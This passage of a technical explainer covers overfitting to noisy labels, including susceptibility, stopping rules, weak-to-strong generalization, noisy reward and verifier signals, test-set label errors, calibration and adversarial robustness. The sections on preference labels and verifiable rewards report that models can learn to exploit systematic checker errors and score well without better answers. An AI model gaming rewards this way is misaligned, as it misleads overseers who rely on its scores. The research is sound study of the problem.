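Forouzesh and colleagues instead tested how readily a network would memorise new wrong labels. They took a network with 95.4% test accuracy after training on clean CIFAR-10 labels, and trained it further on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network took 99 steps to memorise the label. A network of the same type took only two steps after training on a dataset with half its labels randomised, which had left it with a test accuracy of 58.4%.

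They turned this observation into a measure called susceptibility. Before training, they take one small batch of images and give them random labels. After each epoch, they measure the network's loss on this batch, make one update on it, and measure the loss again. The updated copy isn't used for the main training, so the test doesn't teach the network any wrong labels. Susceptibility is the average fall in loss over all epochs so far:

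susceptibility = average of (loss before the update − loss after it)

If the loss falls from 5.0 to 4.2 after one epoch and from 5.0 to 3.6 after the next, the drops are 0.8 and 1.4, so susceptibility, their running average, is 0.8 and then 1.1. Averaging keeps the measure informative when a schedule lowers the learning rate towards zero and late test updates become too small to have any effect. It also makes the measure slower to respond when memorisation begins.

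Across many kinds of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomised, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the mislabelled training images. But low susceptibility alone doesn't show that a network is good, since a network that predicts the same class for every image also memorises nothing. Forouzesh and colleagues therefore combine susceptibility with accuracy on the noisy training labels and divide networks at the average of each measure.

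| Noisy training accuracy | Susceptibility | Average clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 76.0% |
| High | High | 70.6% |
| Low | Low | 52.5% |
| Low | High | 58.2% |

The same combination picked out the best group of networks on CIFAR-10 with human labels and a noise rate of 9%. That group's average accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 85.4% for networks with high training accuracy and high susceptibility.

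Forouzesh and colleagues also compared how well their method and noisy validation ranked networks, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. With 128 examples, their method scored 0.89 and noisy validation 0.46. With 1,024, the scores were 0.88 and 0.83, and with 10,000, they were 0.91 and 0.96. But they first removed about half of the networks for high susceptibility and calculated their own method's score only on the rest, so the two scores don't measure quite the same task.

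Susceptibility is more useful for comparing networks, or saved versions of one network, than as an automatic stopping rule. The researchers suggest choosing a version saved before susceptibility rises sharply, but deciding what counts as sharp takes judgement. Memorisation also doesn't always mean low accuracy. In runs with little noise, they found networks that had memorised every wrong label and still had high test accuracy.

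### Comparing the rules on the same runs

Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules on their MNIST networks. They used half of the 10,000 test images for validation, with freshly drawn noisy labels. On the other half, they measured how far each rule's clean accuracy fell below that of the best epoch. The table gives the average drop in percentage points over ten runs under symmetric noise.

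| Stopping rule | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last epoch | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Plateau of training loss | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Noisy validation, 5,000 examples | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 examples | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Noisy validation, 500 examples | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave, no smoothing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
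| Label Wave, three-epoch average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

The plateau rule stops training at the first epoch at which the training loss has fallen by less than 1% over the previous five. This is almost as bad as not stopping at all, because memorising wrong labels also lowers the training loss, so the loss levels off only after most of the harm to generalisation has occurred.

Noisy validation with only 500 examples lost at most half a point at noise levels up to 60%. It lost more at 80% noise and improved with more examples, as we would expect from the formula's small slope.

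Label Wave did about as well without any held-out data, but only if the smoothing window suited the run. At 80% noise, test accuracy peaked at about the third epoch and then fell quickly, so even a short delay in stopping lost considerable accuracy. Averaging over five epochs raised the loss in accuracy to 5.6 points. In their own analysis on CIFAR-10, however, Yuan and colleagues found that a three-epoch average followed test accuracy more closely than the unsmoothed count. Baygorrea and Gomes used clean labels to select the unsmoothed version, though they confirmed its advantage on separate runs and images. A practitioner would have to choose the window without clean labels.

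The researchers had also planned to test their own rule, which stops training when a measure of how the network spreads its predicted probabilities peaks. It lost only 0.4 points at 40% noise but 31.0 at 60%. A rule that works well at a moderate noise rate can therefore fail badly at a higher one, which matters when the rate is unknown.

Noisy validation and Label Wave remained effective when Baygorrea and Gomes changed the optimiser, the learning rate schedule and the dataset. Their average losses were highest under pair-flip noise on Fashion-MNIST, at 2.0 points for noisy validation with 1,000 examples and 1.7 for Label Wave, compared with 20.1 for the last epoch. The comparison did not include human labelling errors.

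The table slightly favours noisy validation, because the validation examples came from the test set and so did not reduce the training data. Someone with a single noisy dataset would have to hold out part of it, or use held-out data to choose an epoch and then retrain on everything. But noisy validation can compare all the networks saved over a full run. Label Wave stops at the first minimum of its signal, so it can miss a later, better network if test error falls a second time.

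### Finding individual wrong labels

Records from early training can also show which labels are probably wrong. Baygorrea and Gomes ranked training images by their average loss on the given label. They scored each ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

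| Epochs averaged | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.977 |
| First 25 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.846 |
| First 50 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.722 |

The separation is almost perfect over the first ten epochs because the network still predicts the true digit for most mislabelled images, so their wrong labels have a high loss. Once the network memorises a wrong label, the loss on that label is as low as on a correct one. M passed 50% between epochs 18 and 23, so an average over 50 epochs includes many in which memorised wrong labels can no longer be detected from their loss.

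The longer average does much more damage at 80% noise, probably because the losses on correct and wrong labels start closer together. At 20% noise, a network that has learned the noisy probabilities but memorised nothing gives the true digit a probability of 0.8 and each wrong digit 0.022, so its cross-entropy is 0.22 on a correct label and 3.81 on a wrong one. At 80% noise, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.089, and the losses are 1.61 and 2.42. The initial difference of 3.6 at 20% noise is large enough to dominate an average over 50 epochs, but the difference of 0.8 at 80% noise is much more easily obscured by ordinary differences between images as the network fits some labels sooner than others.

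Unlike the loss, scores that ignore the given label work better later in training. Baygorrea and Gomes measured how much each image's predicted probabilities varied between epochs. At 20% noise, this gave an AUC of only 0.62 over ten epochs but 0.97 over 50. The score depends on the network switching its prediction from the true digit to the wrong label, so it becomes useful only after memorisation has begun, when the loss is becoming less reliable.

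The early loss is unlikely to work as well on harder images. In the *Late Stopping* experiment on CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the images with the highest loss were correctly labelled, so deleting them all would have removed thousands of good examples. Chen and colleagues instead kept every training image and replaced its label with the prediction of a network they had selected using noisy validation labels. A second network trained on the new labels reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 40% symmetric noise, compared with 90.1% for the first.

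Someone who has marked the suspected mistakes can also plot accuracy separately for the marked and unmarked labels, and choose a network that fits the correct labels but not the wrong ones. The marking has to be very accurate, however. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomised, Forouzesh and colleagues found that the marking would have to be right for about 96% of images for this method to match selection by susceptibility and training accuracy.

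## What if the wrong labels follow a pattern the model can learn?

Validating on noisy labels works when a model can't predict the errors in labels it hasn't seen. If the errors follow a pattern, a model can learn them just as it learns the task, and then repeat them on new data.

Suppose a labeller sorts emails into "spam" and "legitimate" and wrongly marks every newsletter as spam. Newsletters make up 20% of the emails and are easy to recognise by their unsubscribe links. All the other labels are correct. The table compares a model that copies this labeller with one that is always right.

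| | Training labels | Held-out labels from the same labeller | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labeller | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Always right | 80% | 80% | 100% |

Neither model has a gap between training and held-out accuracy, so the usual sign of overfitting is missing. Someone selecting a model by its accuracy on noisy validation labels would choose the copying model, and a larger validation set would only make that choice more certain.

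The memorised fraction M is 100% for the copying model, although it hasn't memorised any individual email. To tell a learned mistake from a memorised one, developers have to measure M on mislabelled examples outside the training set. M would still be 100% on new mislabelled newsletters. In the digit experiment at 40% symmetric noise, the final network matched 98% of the wrong training labels, but with a test accuracy of 65.9%, it would match only about 4% of random wrong labels on new images.

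The overall noise rate doesn't show whether a pattern in the wrong labels will mislead a model. If the labeller marked a random 30% of newsletters as spam, most newsletters would still have the correct label, and a model that averaged over them would call them legitimate. If the labeller marked 70% as spam, the model would match more of the labels by calling every newsletter spam, even though only 14% of all labels would be wrong.

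### A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied learnable errors in language models. They wanted an analogy for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves, so they let weak models label the training data for stronger ones. A weak model's mistakes depend on what it fails to understand, which makes them partly predictable. The experiment has three steps:

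1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on true labels, and use it to label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those weak labels.
3. Fine-tune the same larger model on true labels, to find the best accuracy it could be expected to reach (the ceiling).

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

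If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested these models on 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling (predicting which of several chatbot responses people prefer). Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. For the largest students, the PGR was often above 50% on the language tasks but usually only about 10% in reward modelling.

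In reward modelling, the accuracy curves depended on the gap between the student and its supervisor. When the gap was small, the student's accuracy on true labels typically rose throughout training. When it was large, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it can't have been memorising individual labels through repetition. Burns and colleagues conclude that it was learning the supervisor's errors. Advani and Saxe's point that training can't overfit if it uses each example only once still holds, but only for accuracy on new labels from the same source. Here the source is the weak supervisor, and accuracy on its labels can improve while accuracy on the true labels falls.

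They also measured the gain from stopping training when accuracy on true labels peaked. In reward modelling, this typically raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points. On the language tasks, it raised the PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end and by 10 points compared with stopping at the best point on weak labels, so validation on weak labels captured only about a third of the available gain. If the supervisor is 20 accuracy points below the ceiling, 15 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy.

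Methods designed for random noise were little help. Burns and colleagues tried generalised cross-entropy, stronger weight decay and dropout, and found no significant improvement. A loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions did much better on the language tasks. It replaces the weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own predicted class

The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the gap between the models was large, it also reduced the advantage of using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training, from about 15 points to 5. Like Liu and colleagues' loss against memorisation, the method relies on the student's own predictions being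 better than the labels.

Larger students reproduced their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models do not easily fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when there is little fine-tuning data. If so, the result may not hold for human supervisors, because a very capable model could probably predict human mistakes well.

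### The same error rate with different patterns

Burns and colleagues tested whether the pattern of errors matters by keeping the error rate fixed and changing which labels were wrong. They started from true labels and flipped as many as the weak supervisor had got wrong, choosing either random labels or those of the longest prompts.

The training curves differed even though the error rates were identical. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. With the weak model's own errors, they often improved at first and then overfit. When the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, students overfit much faster, because length is an easy pattern to learn.

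In a more extreme version, every prompt included a sentence stating the weak model's answer, so the student could easily copy it. The average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence loss it dropped from around 0.8 to 0.046.

A student model that can copy its supervisor doesn't always do so. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) analyses linear classifiers in which the student can represent everything its supervisor has learned and fits every weak label exactly. The supervisor is barely more accurate than guessing. With too few weak labels, the student is also reduced to guessing, but with enough of them its accuracy approaches 100%, because the true direction stands out more clearly in the student's features than in the supervisor's.

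### How accuracy can rise and then fall

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) explains how a student can overtake its supervisor and then lose the advantage. In the paper's artificial data, each input contains random noise and two informative parts, or signals, which can be easy or hard to learn. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. In the main experiment, 40% of examples have only easy signals, 30% have both kinds and 30% have only hard ones.

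The supervisor is a linear network that can't use the hard signals. It guesses on examples that contain only those signals, so it gets about 15% of all labels wrong. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both kinds of signal. Oh and colleagues trained it on three amounts of weakly labelled data.

| Training examples | Accuracy on the weak labels | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Reaches 100% | Stays close to the supervisor's 85% |
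| 2,000 | Rises faster than test accuracy at first | Ends above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | Stays near 85% at first, then rises | Almost perfect early on, then falls |

In the largest run, the student first reaches the 1 − ρ ceiling of about 85% by predicting the true class for nearly every example. It can do this because it learns the hard signal from examples that contain both signals, which the supervisor labels correctly from the easy one. Later, as in Liu and colleagues' proof, the mislabelled examples dominate the updates. These all contain only hard signals, so fitting them may undo what the student learned about those signals. Oh and colleagues proved that the early success occurs, but their explanation of the decline is an intuition supported by experiments.

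They found some support on modified MNIST images. With 500 weakly labelled images, the student scored 84.6%, below its supervisor's 86.1%. It was ahead by 2.4 points with 1,000 images and by 0.7 points with 2,500. The student's accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so the rise and fall in its lead is only suggestive.

### Filtering weak labels and choosing supervisors

Developers who can't tell when to stop training can try to remove the wrong labels. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to supervise a 70-billion-parameter one on mathematics problems. The weak model answered each question ten times, and they kept only the questions where enough of its answers agreed. After training the strong model on these, they used it to answer the discarded questions, filtered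 its answers in the same way and retrained the original strong model on both sets.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the PGR rose from 7.2% without filtering to 98.6% after the first stage and 120.5% after the second. Accuracy rose much less, from 75.2% to 80.3% and then 81.5%, because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only about 5.6 points. The student finished about 1.1 points above the ceiling, which is roughly the standard error for a test of 1,319 questions, so the result doesn't show that filtered weak answers are better than correct ones.

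Strict filtering also removed useful questions. On MATH, a harder set, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Above a certain agreement threshold, the student became less accurate even though a larger share of its training answers were correct. Filtering by agreement also can't catch consistent mistakes, because a wrong answer that the weak model gives all ten times passes even the strictest filter.

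The most accurate of several supervisors may not be the best one to train on. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows this for students that are linear in the labels and trained on squared error. Such a student learns only the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent. Suppose supervisor A has a mean squared error of 5, of which the student can represent 1, and supervisor B has an error of 3, all of which the student can represent. If the student could learn the task perfectly from true labels, it would end with an error of 1 after training on A's labels and 3 after training on B's.

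Li and Cai also proved that unlabelled data isn't enough to determine the best mixture of supervisors. They constructed two cases with the same inputs, the same predictions from two supervisors and the same trained students, but different unseen true labels. The best mixture gives the supervisors weights of 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and the reverse in the other.

A small number of clean labels can settle the question. With m supervisors and n clean labels, the expected error added by choosing imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, however large the student is. Li and Cai tested these results only on synthetic data, and fine-tuning a whole language model violates their linearity assumption. Still, the email example also supports collecting a few clean labels. If somebody carefully relabels 100 randomly chosen emails, about 20 will be newsletters with wrong labels, which is enough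 to reveal the pattern.

### Wrong preference labels

Chatbot developers often train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes errors in these choices as typically instance-dependent, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. It warns that reward models tend to memorise the patterns in these errors, which the chatbot can then exploit to score well without giving better responses.

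Reward models tolerate random errors fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model for five epochs with different shares of the labels randomised. Its accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% when half of the labels were random and 53.2% when all of them were. These are final accuracies, so they don't show whether stopping earlier would have helped. The reward-modelling curves in the weak-to-strong experiments suggest that stopping early can help when the errors come from a much weaker model.

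### Wrong answers used as rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks them. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The training curve shows the average reward, which measures agreement with the checker. The checker may be wrong, just as noisy labels may be.

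Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed checkers that make random errors. The outcome depends on

J = share of correct attempts accepted − share of wrong attempts accepted

If a checker accepts 80% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Correct attempts then receive more reward than average, so they become more common. In the theory, whenever J is positive and the model sometimes finds a correct answer, wrong attempts eventually disappear, and noise only slows this down. When J is negative, wrong attempts come to dominate. If the checker misjudges correct and wrong attempts at the same rate ρ, then J = 1 − 2ρ. With two classes, this is also the slope of accuracy on noisy labels against accuracy on clean labels.

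Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and artificially added errors to the checking. As predicted, validation accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Many real checking errors are systematic, which *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines as depending on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. The paper points out that a model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic tasks. Consistently rejecting certain correct answers had much the same effect as random noise, but consistently accepting certain wrong answers caused anything from an early plateau to a collapse in performance.

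Such errors also occur in ordinary software tests, which may accept programs that don't work. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) identified, before any training, which tasks in an existing test suite would reward wrong programs. It then checked these predictions against what happened during training in three families of models.

A wrong reference answer is another systematic error. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined earlier reports that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from correct ones. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the earlier data were correct. They removed these and trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answers.

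Training with the wrong answers gave an average reward 149% higher than training with correct answers, but final accuracy was 8.5% to 10.0% lower across three groups of benchmarks. Someone who compared only the reward curves would have chosen the worse model. The wrong answers had come from the same base model, so it already tended to produce them and could earn rewards easily. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model.

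Smaller shares of wrong answers also did harm. The average loss was 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong and 9.8% when all were. This seems to contradict Rad and colleagues' finding that noise affects only the speed of learning. The results probably differ because the errors arise in different ways. Random checking errors vary from attempt to attempt, so they average out. If the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct attempt at that problem and accepts every attempt that repeats the mistake. J is then negative for that problem, even if it is positive on average over the whole dataset.

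### Errors in the test set

A model can score higher by reproducing systematic errors in a test set. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* compared 34 image models on the ImageNet validation set. Online workers agreed on a label for most of the images they reviewed, and for 1,428 of these, about 2.9%, their label differed from the given one. When the models were scored on those 1,428 images using the original labels, a large model called NASNet ranked first and the much smaller ResNet-18 ranked last. With the corrected labels, NASNet dropped to 29th and ResNet-18 rose to first.

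NASNet had not trained on these images, so it can't have memorised their labels. The paper suggests that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes better. Burns and colleagues found the reverse, but their student models had only a short fine-tuning run in which to pick up another model's errors, while the image models learned the task itself from human labels.

The way the researchers chose the images may exaggerate the reversal. They used ResNet-50 to flag suspicious labels, and each corrected label was the one ResNet-50 had predicted. This favours models that predict similarly to ResNet-50, which itself came second on the corrected labels.

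The reversal also applies only to this small subset. On the whole validation set, removing the errors left the ranking largely unchanged. ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 only if such images made up about 9% of the test set. The paper's expert reviewers found some that the flagging had missed, and the rates they found imply that these images make up about 5% of the full set. ResNet-50 is therefore probably still the better model on ImageNet.

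Some current benchmarks have far more errors. BIRD tests whether a model can turn a question into a correct database query. In 2025, the company Arcwise corrected 161 of the 498 items (32.3%) in BIRD's Mini-Dev test set. Two researchers on Zhu and Kang's paper inspected the corrections and judged them sound. If each correction changes the expected result, a perfect system would score 67.7% on the original version.

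BIRD's training data is no cleaner. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 600 training items and corrected 372 of them (62%). They trained five models on both the original and corrected samples, and tested both versions of each model on Arcwise's corrected test items. Training on the original sample lowered accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1%. The difference might have looked smaller on the uncorrected test items, because a model that had learned the annotators' habitual mistakes would have received credit for repeating them.

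## What can the curves show about robustness, and what do they miss?

Even a test set with perfect labels measures only one kind of robustness. Researchers use the word for at least four properties:

- accuracy on similar new data despite wrong training labels
- calibration, meaning that a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right
- adversarial robustness, meaning that an attacker can't make the model fail by changing an input slightly
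- accuracy on data from a different source, such as photographs taken in another country or year

A curve of clean test accuracy directly measures only how accurate a network is despite wrong training labels, and only for the noise, learning rate schedule and training length of that run. A curve that stays flat for 200 epochs under symmetric noise doesn't show what would happen under pair-flip noise or in a longer run. Networks trained with MAE looked resistant to wrong labels on MNIST, for example, until Ou and Zhang trained them for much longer.

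### The same accuracy with different confidence

If a calibrated model gives many images a 0.8 probability of being a dog, about 80% of them are dogs. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, so two models can have identical accuracy curves even if only one is calibrated.

The badly written digit from the discussion of symmetric noise, which has a 0.7 probability of being a "4", illustrates this. With 40% symmetric noise, the ideal solution for cross-entropy gives "4" a probability of 0.43, which is too low. MAE's expected value is lowest when all the probability is on the most likely class, so its ideal solution gives "4" a probability of 1, which is too high. Both models predict "4" and are right 70% of the time on digits like this one.

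Olmin and Lindsten proved general versions of both results. Under symmetric noise, the ideal solution for cross-entropy has a higher average entropy, meaning its probabilities are more spread out. For a clear image in a two-class problem with 20% of labels flipped, the probabilities change from 1 and 0 to 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.72 bits. They also proved that the ideal solution under noise is not calibrated for the true labels. In the example, it gives the predicted class a probability of 0.8 on images where it is always right. This doesn't follow from the higher entropy alone, because a model that gives every image the overall class frequencies is very uncertain but perfectly calibrated.

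It has been proved that no symmetric loss guarantees calibration. MAE, for example, produces all-or-nothing probabilities, which would be correct if every image clearly belonged to one class but are overconfident where classes overlap.

In the experiment with points in a plane, the flipped labels lowered clean test accuracy by less than one percentage point, so an accuracy curve would not have shown that the network's predictions had become clearly less certain.

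Validation on noisy labels can't detect this problem. At 40% symmetric noise, a network that gives the correct class of each clear digit a probability of 0.6 matches 60% of the held-out labels, so it appears perfectly calibrated. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 1, as it should for a clear digit, also matches only 60%, so it appears overconfident. Under symmetric noise, noisy validation can therefore show which of two models is more accurate and still give the worse-calibrated one a better calibration score.

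If the noise is symmetric and the noise rate is known, the probabilities can be corrected by reversing the formula for the noisy ones:

true probability = (noisy probability − ρ/(K − 1)) / (1 − ρK/(K − 1))

For a clear digit, this gives (0.6 − 0.044)/0.556 = 1. But Olmin and Lindsten point out that the true noise rate is rarely known, and the correction also requires a network that has not started to memorise individual labels.

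### How fitted wrong labels help an attacker

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly to make a model misclassify it. For images, a common limit is 8/255, so the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under attack.

An attacker can exploit a wrong label that a model has fitted. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues proved that even a low noise rate can make a model vulnerable almost everywhere. Suppose the data form 100 compact, equally common clusters, each containing a single class. In a training set of 100,000 examples with 1% wrong labels, each cluster has about 1,000 examples, of which about 10 are mislabelled. The chance that a given cluster has no mislabelled example is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%, so the chance that every cluster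 has at least one is above 99.5%.

If every cluster contains a mislabelled training point and the model fits every label, each new input is no further than the width of its cluster from a point that the model misclassifies. An attacker who can move inputs that far can fool the model every time. Clean test accuracy can still be 100%, because the model may be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

Sanyal and colleagues also tested this with a simple dataset. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training images by adding random variation to the pixels, and flipped some of the labels. With little variation, the images were too alike for the network to memorise individual labels, and it made few errors with or without an attack. With more variation, the network fitted every label. At one setting, test error stayed close to zero over a range of noise rates while error under attack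 rose sharply. On the full MNIST dataset, error under attack also rose much faster with label noise than ordinary test error.

The timing of the vulnerability supports their explanation. In the experiment with two pictures, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones after 20 updates, and attacks caused relatively few errors. By update 160, it had also fitted the wrong labels, and attacks succeeded far more often. Most successful attacks moved an image close to a mislabelled training image in the network's internal features. A rising memorised fraction can therefore be a sign of growing vulnerability to attacks, even if clean test accuracy stays flat.

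### How general is the effect?

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about clusters. They proved that, with random label noise and enough training data, any classifier that fits every label is vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs. They estimate that the theorem could require about 10⁷⁸⁴ images for MNIST with changes of up to a fifth of the pixel range, but the effect is already visible with 50,000.

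Paleka and Sanyal also showed that no theorem can give a much stronger result without further assumptions, because some classifiers can fit each wrong label while confining the error to a tiny region. Neural networks apparently don't do this, and Paleka and Sanyal suspect that the kinds of solution networks tend to learn make the vulnerability worse.

Human labelling errors harmed robustness less than random errors did. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 until it fitted all of Wei and colleagues' majority-vote labels for CIFAR-10, about 9% of which are wrong. It was almost as robust to attack as a network trained on clean labels, and more robust than one trained with the same rate of random errors. Human errors were also less harmful than random ones on CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the human labels are wrong. They argue that this is because people tend to mislabel unusual images, which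 have few similar images nearby for an attacker to exploit. In support, they found that the images people had mislabelled were less typical than average.

Similar results exist for models that predict numbers. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that benign overfitting can make error under attack explode even if the true function is itself robust. The last word on any one method wouldn't settle whether a better one could avoid the problem, so Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, considered every method that fits the training values. In ordinary prediction, such methods can be as good as any other, in the sense that their error can shrink equally fast as the data grow. Under attack, the error has an additional term:

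average over inputs of the expected maximum of (|noise| − δ)², over the training points within the attacker's reach

Here δ is how far the model may miss each training value, and noise smaller than δ counts as zero. If δ is 0, the attacker can move an input to whichever training point within reach has the largest error. For normally distributed noise, the largest error is typically 0.7 standard deviations with one point in reach, 1.8 with ten and 2.7 with 100. More training data puts more points within reach, so it can make a fully fitted model less robust. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. If δ is large enough, the additional term becomes negligible, so a model can avoid this harm by not fitting the noise too closely.

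### Robust accuracy can fall while clean accuracy rises

The standard defence is adversarial training. Before each update, an attack changes the training images to raise the loss as much as it can within the limit, and the network then trains on the changed images with their original labels.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training often lowers robust accuracy on new images. They call this robust overfitting, and it occurred without any added wrong labels. The table compares results at the epoch with the best robust test accuracy to the average over the last five epochs. In most rows, the attack can change each colour value only by a limited amount. In the row marked "total change", the limit applies to the combined size of all the changes.

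| Dataset | Robust accuracy, best → final | Clean accuracy at the same epochs |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 61.0% → 54.4% | 89.8% → 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% → 48.6% | 86.1% → 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% → 21.4% | 52.7% → 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100, total change | 43.2% → 37.5% | 62.5% → 60.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% → 14.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% |

In the first three rows, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points. Someone choosing between the two stages by clean accuracy would have picked the less robust network. In the last two rows, both measures fell, so the drop in clean accuracy would have been some warning.

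Validation works if it measures accuracy on attacked images. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them after each epoch and kept the network that had the highest accuracy on them. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at the best epoch of the run. Weight penalties and data augmentation did not clearly improve on this when used alone.

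Robust overfitting may be another form of overfitting to noisy labels. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that an attacked image may no longer fit its original label as well, so adversarial training creates label noise even when the original labels are correct. It also describes the fall in robust accuracy as the early part of an epoch-wise double descent. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is worse when the attack is allowed to change the image more, and is fairly mild when changes are limited to 2/255. This fits the label-noise explanation but doesn't rule out others.

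Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to training images that a particular network can't learn robustly. They compared 60 adversarially trained versions of each network at the epoch with the best robust accuracy. All 60 versions of ResNet-18 misclassified the same 5,217 training images, but for a much wider and deeper network the number was 1,559, so most of the 5,217 are not simply mislabelled. In their theory, a small network can't use the features that would identify such images reliably. Further training then makes it memorise their random details, so correctly labelled images can have much the same effect as mislabelled ones.

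Adversarial training also makes ordinary curves harder to interpret. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-50, adversarial training with the strongest attack they used lowered clean training accuracy from 99.98% to 86.03% and clean test accuracy from 95.25% to 81.62%. Accuracy fell partly because the network no longer memorised rare or mislabelled images, but on a standard plot the drop could look like underfitting.

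They also randomised 15% of the MNIST training labels. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels. But randomising 15% of 60,000 labels makes about 8,100 of them wrong, so the network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels. This weakens the evidence that it resisted memorisation.

### Accuracy on data from another source

Models that are more accurate on test data from the same source as their training data are usually also more accurate on data from a different source. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that fitting wrong labels can reverse this relationship.

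In their explanation, a signal predicts the true class, while nuisance features are irrelevant to the task. As in Liu and colleagues' proof, a model can't use the signal to fit wrong labels, so it has to use nuisance features. It needs more of these features as it fits more wrong labels.

Suppose the signal is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and each nuisance feature varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The model predicts the first class if the weighted sum of its features is positive. In the new data, every nuisance feature shifts by 0.2 in the direction that lowers this sum. The table uses made-up weights to compare a model trained on a small noisy dataset with one trained on a larger dataset.

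| Training set | Weight on the signal | Nuisance weights | Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 25 weights of size 0.1 | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| Large | 2.5 | 100 weights of size 0.1 | 99.4% | 84.6% |

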